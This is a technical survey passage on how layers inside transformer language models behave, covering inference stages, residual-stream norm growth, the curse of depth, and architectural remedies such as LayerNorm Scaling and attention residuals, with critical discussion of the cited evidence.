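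Layers also counteract one another when none have been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's update, mainly in the first two thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring updates was about −0.2. Updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles to each other or pointed in similar directions.

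Training produces this pattern, which was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues also report that a layer corrects more strongly when they strengthen the update before it. They describe this as proposing and rejecting, where one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit.

Corrections were more common on some tokens than on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction whenever the cosine between neighbouring updates was below −0.1. They found an average of 12.4 corrections on the line-break token and 7.6 on "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had among the most corrections, perhaps because their meaning depends more on the surrounding text. This may help explain why arithmetic is sensitive to missing layers, though the counts alone do not show that the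 corrections are necessary.

If the updates from two neighbouring layers have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 between them means that the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Deleting the first layer would then remove only about four fifths of its update, if the second layer no longer made that correction. This reduction is too small to explain why most deletions barely affect the model on ordinary text.

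GPT-2 does not show this systematic correction between neighbouring layers, yet it tolerated deletions and swaps better than Pythia did. Mistral does show it and also tolerates reordering well. So a model can tolerate reordering without such correction, and its tolerance does not mean that neighbouring layers work independently.

Self-repair in general is also a limited explanation. It makes up for only part of the loss, and when a range of layers is missing, the layers that would have compensated may be missing too.

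## Do language models pass through distinct stages of inference?

Deleting a middle layer barely affects a model's predictions on ordinary text, but deleting the first layer ruins them, so layers at different depths seem to do different jobs. Lad and colleagues propose that a model goes through four stages between reading a token and predicting the next one:

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed job | Main observations |
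|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join the pieces of a word or name | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Work out properties of the token and its context | Simple classifiers can read more and more from the stream, but the logit lens shows little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | Midpoint to about 90% of depth | Turn these properties into scores for possible next tokens | Many neurons promote particular tokens, and the logit lens approaches the final prediction |
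| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove leftover features and adjust the model's confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues looked for these stages in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that the stages describe averages over many tokens. In 2024 they called the stages universal, but in the published abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* they claim only to have observed them across various model families and sizes.

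Suppose a model reads "The company sells advanced", with the last word split into "ad" and "vanced". Detokenization would join the two pieces into one word. Feature engineering would add features indicating that the word is an adjective, that a noun should follow, and that the topic is a company's products. During prediction ensembling, neurons would raise the scores of "technology", "systems" and "equipment". Residual sharpening would then lower the scores of unsuitable candidates, such as a second "advanced".

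### Detokenization

The term "detokenization" comes from 2022 work by Elhage and others. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), they found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

Lad and colleagues tested whether early layers gather local context by measuring the share of each layer's attention that goes to the previous five tokens. This share was highest in the early layers and declined with depth. They also found an attention head near the start of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece.

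Csordás and colleagues object that the share may decline only because later layers draw on more distant tokens, or on more of them. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens gives 25% of it to the last five, while one that spreads it evenly over 1,000 tokens gives them 0.5%, even though it gathers no less context. The measurement therefore shows that early attention is more local, but not that early layers assemble words or that later layers stop collecting information.

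Deleting the first layer would disrupt the later layers whatever the first layer's job was, so the resulting damage is not good evidence for detokenization either.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) offers a more direct test by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token into pieces. If the model joins the pieces, the residual stream at the last piece should come to resemble the stream for the intact word. The paper measures this resemblance by cosine similarity at the second-to-last layer.

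The model's predictions depended heavily on how the word was split. After "ad" and "vanced", they were almost the same as after the intact word, and included "technology". After "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if it were completing "draft" or "diet".

To find where the model joins the pieces of a split word, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones. For example, the model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". They copied the output of one component at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and checked whether the residual stream moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than copying the output of any other single component.

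They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both split after "fo". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. This process is specific to joining the pieces of a word. In a similar test on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words.

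The same two steps appeared in twelve models, within the first 6–30% of their layers. Words split into more pieces need more layers, because the middle pieces pass information along. A third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

These experiments cover only words that also exist as single tokens, so rare words and names may work differently. Detokenization still has the best support of the four stages, because Busigin and Pinter changed the proposed mechanism and saw how this affected the word the model reconstructed.

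### Feature engineering

The evidence for feature engineering comes partly from probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from the stream. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes for places and dates improved quickly but smoothly in the first half of a model. In other experiments they cite, changing the stream at these depths had the largest effect on sentiment or on whether the model treated a statement as true. These studies used various models and tasks, so they don't establish a common depth at which feature engineering begins or ends.

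In the models Lad and colleagues studied, the logit lens's predictions got little closer to the model's final prediction during this stage. They conclude that the layers produce features without yet using them to predict a token. But these layers may already represent a prediction in coordinates that the logit lens can't decode. In Pythia, the predictions from Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens improved fairly smoothly with depth. A tuned lens can extract a prediction before the model has formed it, but the smooth improvement still makes the flat logit-lens result weak evidence for a separate stage.

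### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

Each fixed MLP vector that Geva and colleagues translated into a list of words belongs to one neuron. A prediction neuron's vector strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and has little effect on the rest, while a suppression neuron's vector strongly lowers the logits of a few tokens.

Lad and colleagues identified these neurons using two statistics, kurtosis and skew. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the others. Skew is positive when those values are higher than the rest and negative when they are lower. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and a neuron adds 5 to one logit and nothing to the other nine. The kurtosis is 8.1 and the skew is +2.7, compared with 3 and 0 for a normal distribution. If the neuron subtracts 5 instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes −2.7, which makes it a suppression neuron.

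Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the models and were most common at about 85% of depth. As their number rose, the KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the model's final prediction fell faster. Phi-1 also fits this pattern, since it had fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models and its divergence fell less steeply.

However, both measurements depend on the output matrix. If the stream's coordinates gradually changed to match that matrix, the logit lens would become more accurate and more neurons would count as prediction neurons, even if the early layers were already promoting tokens in different coordinates. The two trends together are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the measurements were independent.

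Lad and colleagues tested whether prediction and suppression neurons act as an ensemble. They trained probes on the activity of 32 of the most active ones to predict whether the next token would end in "ing". Probes on several neurons did better than probes on one, and probes on some groups of prediction neurons did better than the model.

I don't think this is much evidence for ensembling. A probe with several inputs can give no weight to the unhelpful ones, so it should usually do at least as well as a probe with one. The comparison with the model is also uneven, because the probe only makes a yes-or-no prediction, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary. To show that the neurons contribute independently, we would need to switch some off and check that the others don't change.

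### Residual sharpening

In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in all the models, and the MLP updates are largest. Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers delete features the model no longer needs, rule out unsuitable tokens, or correct the model's confidence.

If the last layers sharpen a prediction, its entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, should fall. But in some Pythia models the entropy of the logit-lens prediction rises at the end. Lad and colleagues explain this as the model reducing overconfidence in its prediction. That may be right, but their hypothesis then allows entropy to rise or fall, so measuring entropy can't test it. "Sharpening" is also a misleading name for layers that sometimes flatten the distribution.

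The evidence suggests that the last layers do something unusual, but it doesn't show that they do the same thing in every model. Attention output rises suddenly in GPT-2's final layer but not in the other model families, and Lad and colleagues can only guess at the cause. GPT-2 uses the same weights for its embedding table and its output matrix, which may force the last layer to do extra work.

### Other ways to divide a model's depth

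Other researchers have divided the layers differently. Sun and colleagues separate a model's first and last layers from a large middle section, whose layers seem to share one representation space. A 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues, cited by Lad and colleagues, divides multilingual models into an input space, a concept space and an output space. On this account, the model first represents the input words, then a meaning that depends less on the language, and finally the words it will output.

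*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar sequence. On one multilingual prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the final answer.

Gupta and colleagues divide the layers in yet another way. In their guess-and-refine account, the model predicts from the earliest layers, where Lad and colleagues see hardly any prediction.

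According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three stages, beginning with mixing and then compression. Mixing is high when attention spreads evenly over many tokens and zero when each token attends to only one. It often peaks in early layers, but in Llama it can also be high in the middle. This supports Csordás and colleagues' objection, because middle layers can attend little to the last five tokens and still gather plenty of context.

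In the compression stage, a few very large entries dominate the stream and its entropy drops sharply. The looped models in the same study did not consistently show this, so not every transformer seems to need compression.

Csordás and colleagues also cite Skean and colleagues, who found an information bottleneck in the middle layers. Yet representations from intermediate layers often worked better for other tasks than those from the last layer. This would make sense if the middle layers discard surface details and the last ones specialize in choosing a token.

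These divisions overlap, but their boundaries differ. Most have an early stage concerned with the input and a late one concerned with the output. They differ mainly in whether the middle is one stage or several. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found a sharp change near the midpoint, roughly where Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction ensembling.

### Stages in larger models

The Anthropic study tested much larger models than Lad and colleagues did. It divides the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into an early band, a "workspace" from about 38% to 92% of depth, and a final "motor" band that prepares the next token. In the workspace, the Jacobian lens shows concepts that the model can report and reason with. By depth, the workspace would include the second half of feature engineering and most of prediction ensembling.

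Several measurements change near these boundaries:

- Before about a third of the depth, the Jacobian lens gives mostly meaningless readings. In the last few layers, its readings quickly come to match the next token.
- In the workspace, the same concept tends to stay at the top of the readings over several tokens. Before and after it, the readings depend much more on the individual token.
- MLPs in the workspace amplify the directions that the lens reads by up to about ten times as much as random directions. Before it, they amplify both about equally.

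All these measurements use the Jacobian lens or its directions, so the early band might contain concepts that the lens can't read. The researchers therefore ran a test without the lens. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured whether the stream was closer to its state for the first country or the second.

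In early layers, the stream followed the mixture roughly in proportion. From about 38% of depth onwards, it was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them at some threshold. This is good evidence that something changes by that depth, because the measurement doesn't depend on the lens.

Still, a series of similar refinements can produce a sharp choice that looks like a separate stage. Suppose every layer squares the odds in favour of the leading country. A mixture that starts at 60% for one country then rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four layers. The researchers also measured only 25 evenly spaced layers, which they say makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models the change was more gradual. They chose the boundary of the motor band after looking at the data.

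Stages may also depend on the task. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) finds a different set of four stages when models solve mathematical word problems. The last three are choosing the operation, connecting it with the right numbers, and computing the result. They occurred in the same order in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but at different depths:

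| Model | Layers | Operation planning | Connecting the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 45% (about layer 36) | 50% (about layer 40) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | about 65% (layer 27) | about 77% (layer 32) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | about 65% (layer 31) | about 77% (layer 37) |

The layer numbers, which I calculated from the percentages, are somewhat closer together than the percentages. We would expect this if a calculation needs the same number of steps however many layers the model has, but three models from different families are far too few to establish that.

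In Llama, the computation stage takes up the whole second half of the layers. Lad and colleagues would assign most of those layers to prediction ensembling. Both descriptions can be true, because when the next token is a number, calculating the number is also predicting the token. The name of a stage therefore depends partly on what the researchers chose to measure.

### Refinement within stages and change between them

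Stages are compatible with refinement if the layers within a stage refine one representation and the network forms a new one between stages, as Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks. A transformer's architecture doesn't divide its layers into stages, so any stages must result from training.

The best evidence for refinement within a stage comes from an experiment in which Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They compared each moved layer's update with its own normal update and with the normal update of the layer it replaced. If layers contribute independently, a moved layer should keep making its own normal update. If they refine an estimate, a layer moved one place earlier should do some of the work normally done there, because the layer that usually does it has not yet run.

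When MLPs in the feature engineering region ran one place early, their updates were more similar to those of the layers they replaced than to their own normal updates, as the refinement view predicts. The effect was stronger in Pythia. In the second half of both models, the MLPs mostly kept their own updates, which were nearly at right angles to those of their neighbours. We would expect this from an ensemble, and it fits the name "prediction ensembling" better than the probe experiment does.

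So refinement may describe the MLPs in the first half of these models, and the ensemble view may describe the MLPs in the second half. Attention was less consistent across models, since neighbouring attention updates became unrelated in the second half of Pythia but more similar in the second half of GPT-2. Repeating this test on larger models would be useful, because it distinguishes the two views much better than accuracy does.

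These results conflict with a uniform ensemble, in which layers at every depth make the same kind of contribution. In such an ensemble, the layers that join words would not cluster near the start, and suppression neurons would not cluster near the end. But the layers could still form several ensembles in sequence, with many parallel contributions within each stage.

Averages over many tokens make it hard to tell how distinct such stages are. Suppose every token switches abruptly from feature engineering to prediction, but at layers ranging from 8 to 24. The average would change smoothly over those 16 layers, as if there were no stages. Following individual tokens would show the abrupt changes.

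A model can also pass through a sequence of stages in very few dependent steps. If the layers within each of the four stages worked in parallel as far as possible, a prediction might need only five such steps. Detokenization would take two, because the MLP needs the other piece of the word, which attention has to bring in first, and the other three stages would take one each.

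## Why does the residual stream grow with depth, and what does the growth do to later layers?

Late layers usually add their updates to a much longer vector than early layers do. Pre-norm leaves the residual stream itself unscaled, so an update of fixed length changes the stream proportionally less in a late layer than in an early one. If this effect is strong enough, the last layers of a deep model may matter little simply because their updates are small relative to the stream.

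### How fast can a running sum grow?

Write r for the relative update size and c for the cosine similarity between the update u and the stream h. The new length follows from

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖²(1 + 2rc + r²)

An update at right angles to the stream (c = 0) still lengthens the stream. Its length stays constant only if the cosine is negative, at −r/2.

Suppose every update has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The sum of L updates then has squared length L, so its length is √L. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that the next layer would need an output about √L long to overwrite this sum. Another update of length 1 is 1/√L as long as the sum, which is 50% after 4 updates, 20% after 25 and 10% after 100.

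In an untrained pre-norm transformer, the squared norm of the residual stream should grow roughly linearly with depth. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* derives this growth, and *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reaches the same result for the variance of the stream's entries, which is the squared norm divided by the number of entries if their mean is zero. The second paper concludes that layers near the output affect the output much less than earlier layers do.

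If every layer's update is the same size, the norm grows at most linearly with depth, and it grows that fast only when the updates all point the same way. For the norm to keep growing by a constant percentage per layer, the updates must get larger with depth.

### Growth in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows at a roughly constant rate for ordinary tokens, about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. This is a 4.9-fold increase, and the same rate over all 48 layers would give an 8.3-fold increase. If the updates were equal in size and at right angles to each other, the norm would grow only 2.9-fold between layers 5 and 41.

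The update needed for 4.5% growth depends on its direction:

| Cosine between update and stream | Relative update size | Change in the stream's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned) | 4.5% | 0° |
| 0.2 | 16% | 9° |
| 0 (at right angles) | 30% | 17° |
| −0.2 | 56% | 32° |

When an update points in the same direction as the residual stream, normalization gives the next sublayer the same input as if there had been no update. The same growth in the stream's norm can therefore come from a layer that leaves the next sublayer's input unchanged or from one that turns the stream by 32 degrees.

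In GPT-2 XL, the attention and MLP outputs have norms too small to produce the residual stream's growth if they are orthogonal to the stream. They must therefore point partly in the stream's direction, which amplifies some of what it already contains.

Later layers could write longer updates because their weights are larger, or because the stream contains more features by then, which might produce larger outputs even though normalization gives every input the same length. There is evidence for larger weights in both the attention and MLP sublayers. The norms of the matrices that determine what each attention head writes for a given input grow at about the same rate as the attention output. When the MLPs receive random vectors of standard length, their outputs grow between layers 30 and 43 at the same rate as in normal use. The random inputs have no more features at one depth than at another,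 so this growth must come from the layers themselves.

However, this explanation is incomplete. The random vectors activate about four times as many MLP neurons as real inputs do and produce much longer outputs. No single MLP weight matrix grows at the expected rate. Between about layers 5 and 20, part of the growth seems to come from a rising share of active neurons.

Not every model follows this pattern. The residual stream's norm grows faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small, and it falls across some layers in some models from EleutherAI, the developer of Pythia.

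### Is it easier to outweigh old content than to erase it?

The residual stream may grow exponentially because a layer can outweigh old content more easily than it can erase it. To erase a vector v, the layer has to add exactly −v, but normalization removes the information about v's length from the layer's input. Suppose v has length 10 in a stream of length 100, and length 20 in a stream of length 200. The two streams can be identical after normalization, yet erasing v requires an update of length 10 in the first and 20 in the second. If each layer instead makes its new content a few per cent longer than the last layer's, old content becomes a smaller share of the stream without any layer having to cancel it.

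This is still a guess, and the models whose norm falls are evidence that cancellation is possible. Patrawala and colleagues also found that neighbouring layers often reverse part of each other's updates. A layer could learn the typical norm of the stream at its depth and use that to erase content approximately. It would still erase too little for tokens with unusually large norms and too much for tokens with unusually small ones. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes this problem for layer outputs in general.

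Training normally includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Figliolia and Millidge argue that this penalty keeps later layers from producing updates long enough to match the stream. But each normalization also has adjustable gains, which multiply its output, and developers often exempt them from weight decay. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that these gains produce the longer outputs, in which case the penalty may do little to limit the length of later layers' updates.

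### Can later layers still use early information?

Normalization multiplies everything in the stream by the same factor. A vector from an early layer therefore keeps its direction and its size relative to other early vectors, but it makes up a shrinking share of what later layers receive as the stream grows. For example, a vector of length 10 is 10% as long as a stream of length 100. After the stream passes through 30 more layers, growing 4.5% per layer, its length is 375, and the early vector is 2.7% as long.

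A later layer can compensate for the stream's growth with large weights in the direction of a vector written by an early layer, but those weights also amplify everything else along that direction. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 entries, and a random vector with that many entries typically has about 1/√1600, or 2.5%, of its length along any given direction. The early layer's vector would therefore be about as strong as the rest of the stream along its direction.

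If the layers in between write little in that direction, the background is much weaker and large weights can recover the vector. Later layers can therefore still read early information despite the growth, but only if it is protected from interference or amplified along the way.

### How far back does a layer's input matter?

The effective layer horizon is a proposed measure of how far back a layer's useful input reaches. Measuring it involves giving each layer after the first few only the sum of the updates from the k layers before it, instead of the usual residual stream. The horizon is the smallest k for which the model's outputs or abilities stay essentially the same.

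GPT-2 small seems to have no such horizon. In GPT-2 XL, the loss is nearly 9 with the shortest horizons and falls smoothly towards the intact model's 3.14 as the horizon lengthens, with most of the improvement between horizons of 10 and 25. Recent updates appear to matter most, but there is no sharp cutoff.

The test is flawed because a longer horizon also leaves more layers undamaged. With a horizon of 25, the first 25 layers still receive everything they normally would, so the loss would fall as the horizon gets longer even if later layers used information from all distances equally. Applying the restriction only after layer 20, with horizons of up to 20, would keep the number of damaged layers constant, but it would not test the first 20 layers. Removing most of the stream also gives layers inputs unlike those in training, which can harm the model even if the missing information was unimportant.

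A short horizon would be evidence against the ensemble view. In a 48-layer model with a horizon of 12, information from layer 1 could reach layer 48 only if at least three layers in between read it and wrote it to the stream again. Direct paths from the first layers to the output would hardly matter, and any computation that spanned the model would have to pass through a chain of layers.

Such a long chain need not involve much reasoning, though, because the three intermediate layers might only amplify the information so that it doesn't fade, without computing anything new. A later layer could also bypass the chain by using large weights to read the faint component directly, if little else is written in the same direction.

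### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that nearly half the layers in common language models are less effective than expected, and that pre-norm is the cause. They find the pattern in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

Their argument concerns a layer's derivative, or Jacobian. For y = x + F(Norm(x)), this is

I + F′·Norm′(x)

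where F′ is the derivative of F, and Norm′(x) is inversely proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the stream's entries. If the stream is twice as long, a change of the same size alters its direction half as much, and so has half the effect on F. If σ keeps growing and F′ stays about the same, the derivative approaches the identity matrix I.

For the network as a whole, Sun and colleagues bound the norm of the derivative by a product over the layers:

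∏(1 + A/σₗ + B/σₗ²)

A and B depend on the weights. If σ grows exponentially, this product stays below a fixed limit no matter how many layers the network has. With 4.5% growth per layer, for example, the terms A/σₗ add up to at most about 23 times the first term, and the first 16 layers contribute about half of that total.

A derivative close to I means that F hardly responds to small changes in the stream. Later layers behave this way under the ensemble view, so a growing stream could push a network towards ensemble-like behaviour. Such a layer can still contribute substantially to the output. For example, a layer that always adds 2 points to the score for "cat" has a derivative of exactly I.

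The argument also assumes both similar weights at every depth and exponential growth in the norm, but these assumptions conflict. Similar weights would keep F′ about the same, but they would also produce updates of about the same length, which can't make the norm grow exponentially. Sun and colleagues' theory gives exponential growth only as an upper bound. In GPT-2 XL, the norm does grow exponentially over many layers, but later layers produce longer updates. F′ can therefore grow along with σ, and the derivative need not approach I.

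So a growing norm doesn't show that later layers are getting weaker. If the norm grows by a constant percentage per layer, the updates may even be growing in proportion to the stream. The size of each update relative to the stream is more informative, and Csordás and colleagues measured it in Llama 3.1.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, tested the connection by training models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers' derivatives were closer to the identity matrix. They also replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. The share of useful layers fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer model.

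Their results table gives somewhat different figures, with 12 useful layers out of 12 and 18 out of 32. Even so, the number of useful layers rose and perplexity improved from 13.72 to 13.47, so the extra layers helped, though with diminishing returns. The experiment can't show that variance caused the diminishing returns, because both changed with depth.

### Does slowing the growth make later layers more useful?

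Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of the normalizations in layer l by 1/√l. Layer 16, for example, receives an input a quarter as long as usual. In a model with 130 million parameters, this reduced the variance at the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. Perplexity fell at every size in their main comparison:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm Scaling |
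|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

The scaling also improved a model with 7 billion parameters, lowering its loss after 20 billion tokens from 2.69 to 2.50. In the smallest model, removing late layers did more harm with the scaling than without it, as we would expect if the scaling made those layers more important.

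However, lower variance may not be the main reason for the gains. Sun and colleagues also tried scaled initialization, which makes some weights smaller before training begins. The variance at the last layer again rose to as much as 175, yet perplexity in the smallest model fell to 26.04. This drop was about 70% as large as the one from LayerNorm Scaling.

It is also unclear from the geometry whether LayerNorm Scaling should help later layers. Suppose scaling down a layer's input shrinks its output by the same factor, so that the updates have lengths 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. If the updates are at right angles to each other, the stream has length 1.8 after 15 layers, and the next update has length 0.25, or 14% of the stream's length. Without scaling, it would be 26%. LayerNorm Scaling slows the stream's growth, but it shrinks the late updates by a larger factor than it shrinks the stream. Training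 may compensate by increasing the weights, so we have to measure the actual effect.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested LayerNorm Scaling in much longer training runs, using models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens. In the larger model, LayerNorm Scaling left the loss almost unchanged, at 1.97 compared with 1.96 for ordinary pre-norm. The score on math word problems fell from 13.75 to 11.0, while the score on a set of simple artificial reasoning tasks rose from 34.84 to 44.38. Predictions from intermediate layers came close to the final prediction earlier than in the ordinary model, so the later layers seem to have contributed less.

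This is good evidence that LayerNorm Scaling is not a general fix. The short training runs in the original comparison may explain the difference, since an early advantage can disappear with more data. At least one later training recipe for small models, *IMU-1* (2026), nevertheless uses the method.

Kapl and colleagues made later layers more useful in another way. They began training with a shallow model and gradually inserted copies of its middle layers. The final 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same pre-norm architecture as the ordinary one. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. How much late layers contribute therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on pre-norm.

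### Changing the running sum

Some developers limit the growth mainly to keep training stable. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report on a large language model, describes normalizing each sublayer's output as well as its input, and starting with smaller gains in deeper networks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds a rule that divides the sum of n sublayer outputs by √n.

Dividing the sum prevents very large numbers, but it doesn't by itself stop early content from fading. The whole stream shrinks by the same factor, so every update keeps the same share of the total, and the next normalization would have removed the factor anyway. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) uses ordinary pre-norm layers within a group and normalizes the outer stream after each group. This also resets the stream's length without changing the relative sizes of the vectors already in it, but it can give the next group's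 updates a larger effect because they are added to a stream that has not been growing since the first layer.

Figliolia and Millidge control the relative update size more directly. Their first design multiplied each update by the stream's current length, but this was unstable because updates early in training point largely along the stream, which made it grow exponentially. Their final design removes the part of the update that points along the stream, sets the length of the rest, and tracks the stream's length separately, so each layer mainly changes the stream's direction rather than its length.

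With this design, layers at different depths had similar effects on the stream. Training loss was lower than in standard transformers, and the gains were largest in the deepest models. This supports the idea that small relative updates limit late layers. But the design also lets each layer vary the length of its update with the input, so equal influence may not explain all of the gain.

Figliolia and Millidge's explanation of the problem is less well supported than their remedy. They attribute weak late layers to weight decay, but Muhtar and colleagues found that stronger weight decay was associated with lower variance and more effective layers. Both findings can be true if weight decay shrinks early updates as well as late ones, because the late updates are then added to a stream with a smaller norm.

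*Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that each layer compares its learned query vector with the embedding and the output of every earlier layer. Softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. Layer 40 can therefore give half its weight to the output of layer 3, however large the outputs of the layers in between are. A more efficient version adds outputs normally within groups of layers and takes the weighted average over the groups.

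In Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals*, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The paper reports an increase from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only from 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU. The lower-overhead version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation.

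Sebastian Raschka's article *attention residuals* describes the method's improvements as consistent but modest, with an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in use. His *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the method. DeepSeek V4 has a wider residual path instead. Some of the largest models of 2026 no longer use the plain running sum.

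These gains suggest that a fixed sum is not the best way to pass information through many layers. They don't show that the sum's growing length is the main problem, because attention residuals both limit the length and let each layer use earlier outputs selectively. A fixed average would only limit the length, so comparing it with attention residuals would help separate the two effects.

### Large spikes at the first token

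At a few tokens, a few entries of the stream can become "massive activations", often several orders of magnitude larger than typical entries (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they occur most often at the first token, but also at punctuation and common words such as "the".

Unlike the general growth of the stream, these spikes appear abruptly in one layer, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single entry in the input to one MLP. When that entry passes a threshold, the MLP produces the spike.

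A spike also affects later layers differently. After normalization, its few huge entries dominate the vector and the rest almost disappears, so the normalized vector is nearly the same whatever the text. Later tokens often direct a large share of their attention to the token with the spike, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a large stream does almost no harm to a pre-norm model's forward pass but affects the gradients in training.

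Spikes can distort averages over tokens. Suppose 999 tokens have streams with a norm of 100 and the first token has a stream with a norm of 10,000. The spike raises the average norm by about 10%, but it makes the average squared norm, and with it the variance, about 11 times as high. Measurements of variance such as those of Muhtar and colleagues are therefore hard to interpret unless spike tokens are measured separately. Such a spike does not explain the 4.5% growth in GPT-2 XL, because that figure leaves out the marker at the start of the text, whose norm grows much faster in the first layers.

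## How much of its depth does a trained language model use?

Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B change the residual stream much less than layers in the first half. They conclude that the model gathers information in roughly its first 40 layers and uses the other 40 mainly to adjust its prediction of the next token. They used ten random GSM8K problems for most of the measurements, but repeated many of the measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on three Qwen 3 models.

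### The size and direction of updates

For each layer, Csordás and colleagues measured the average relative update size:

‖aₗ + mₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

It was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the stream it was added to. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few layers, and mostly negative in the rest of the first half. Near the middle it abruptly turned positive. They interpret negative values as a sign that features are being erased, and positive values as a sign that existing ones are being strengthened.

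A positive cosine between a layer's update and the residual stream doesn't rule out new features, as they acknowledge. If the stream is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0.1, 0.1), the cosine is 0.71, but half of the update's squared length is in a direction the stream did not contain.

The Qwen 3 models fit the pattern less well. Their relative update size was steadier, especially in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B seems to use all its layers, and its late layers contribute more than its early ones.

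### Late layers depend little on one another

To see which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, leaving out layer s the second time. Writing h̄ for the stream in the second run, they measured how much the update of each later layer l changed:

‖(hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) − (h̄ₗ₊₁ − h̄ₗ)‖ / ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

The result is 0 if layer l adds the same vector as before, and 1 if the change has the same length as the original update. In the cat example, deleting layer 2 gives 0 for layer 3 of the voting network. In the refining network it gives 1, because layer 3 adds 2 points instead of 1. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, in case only a few tokens need a late layer.

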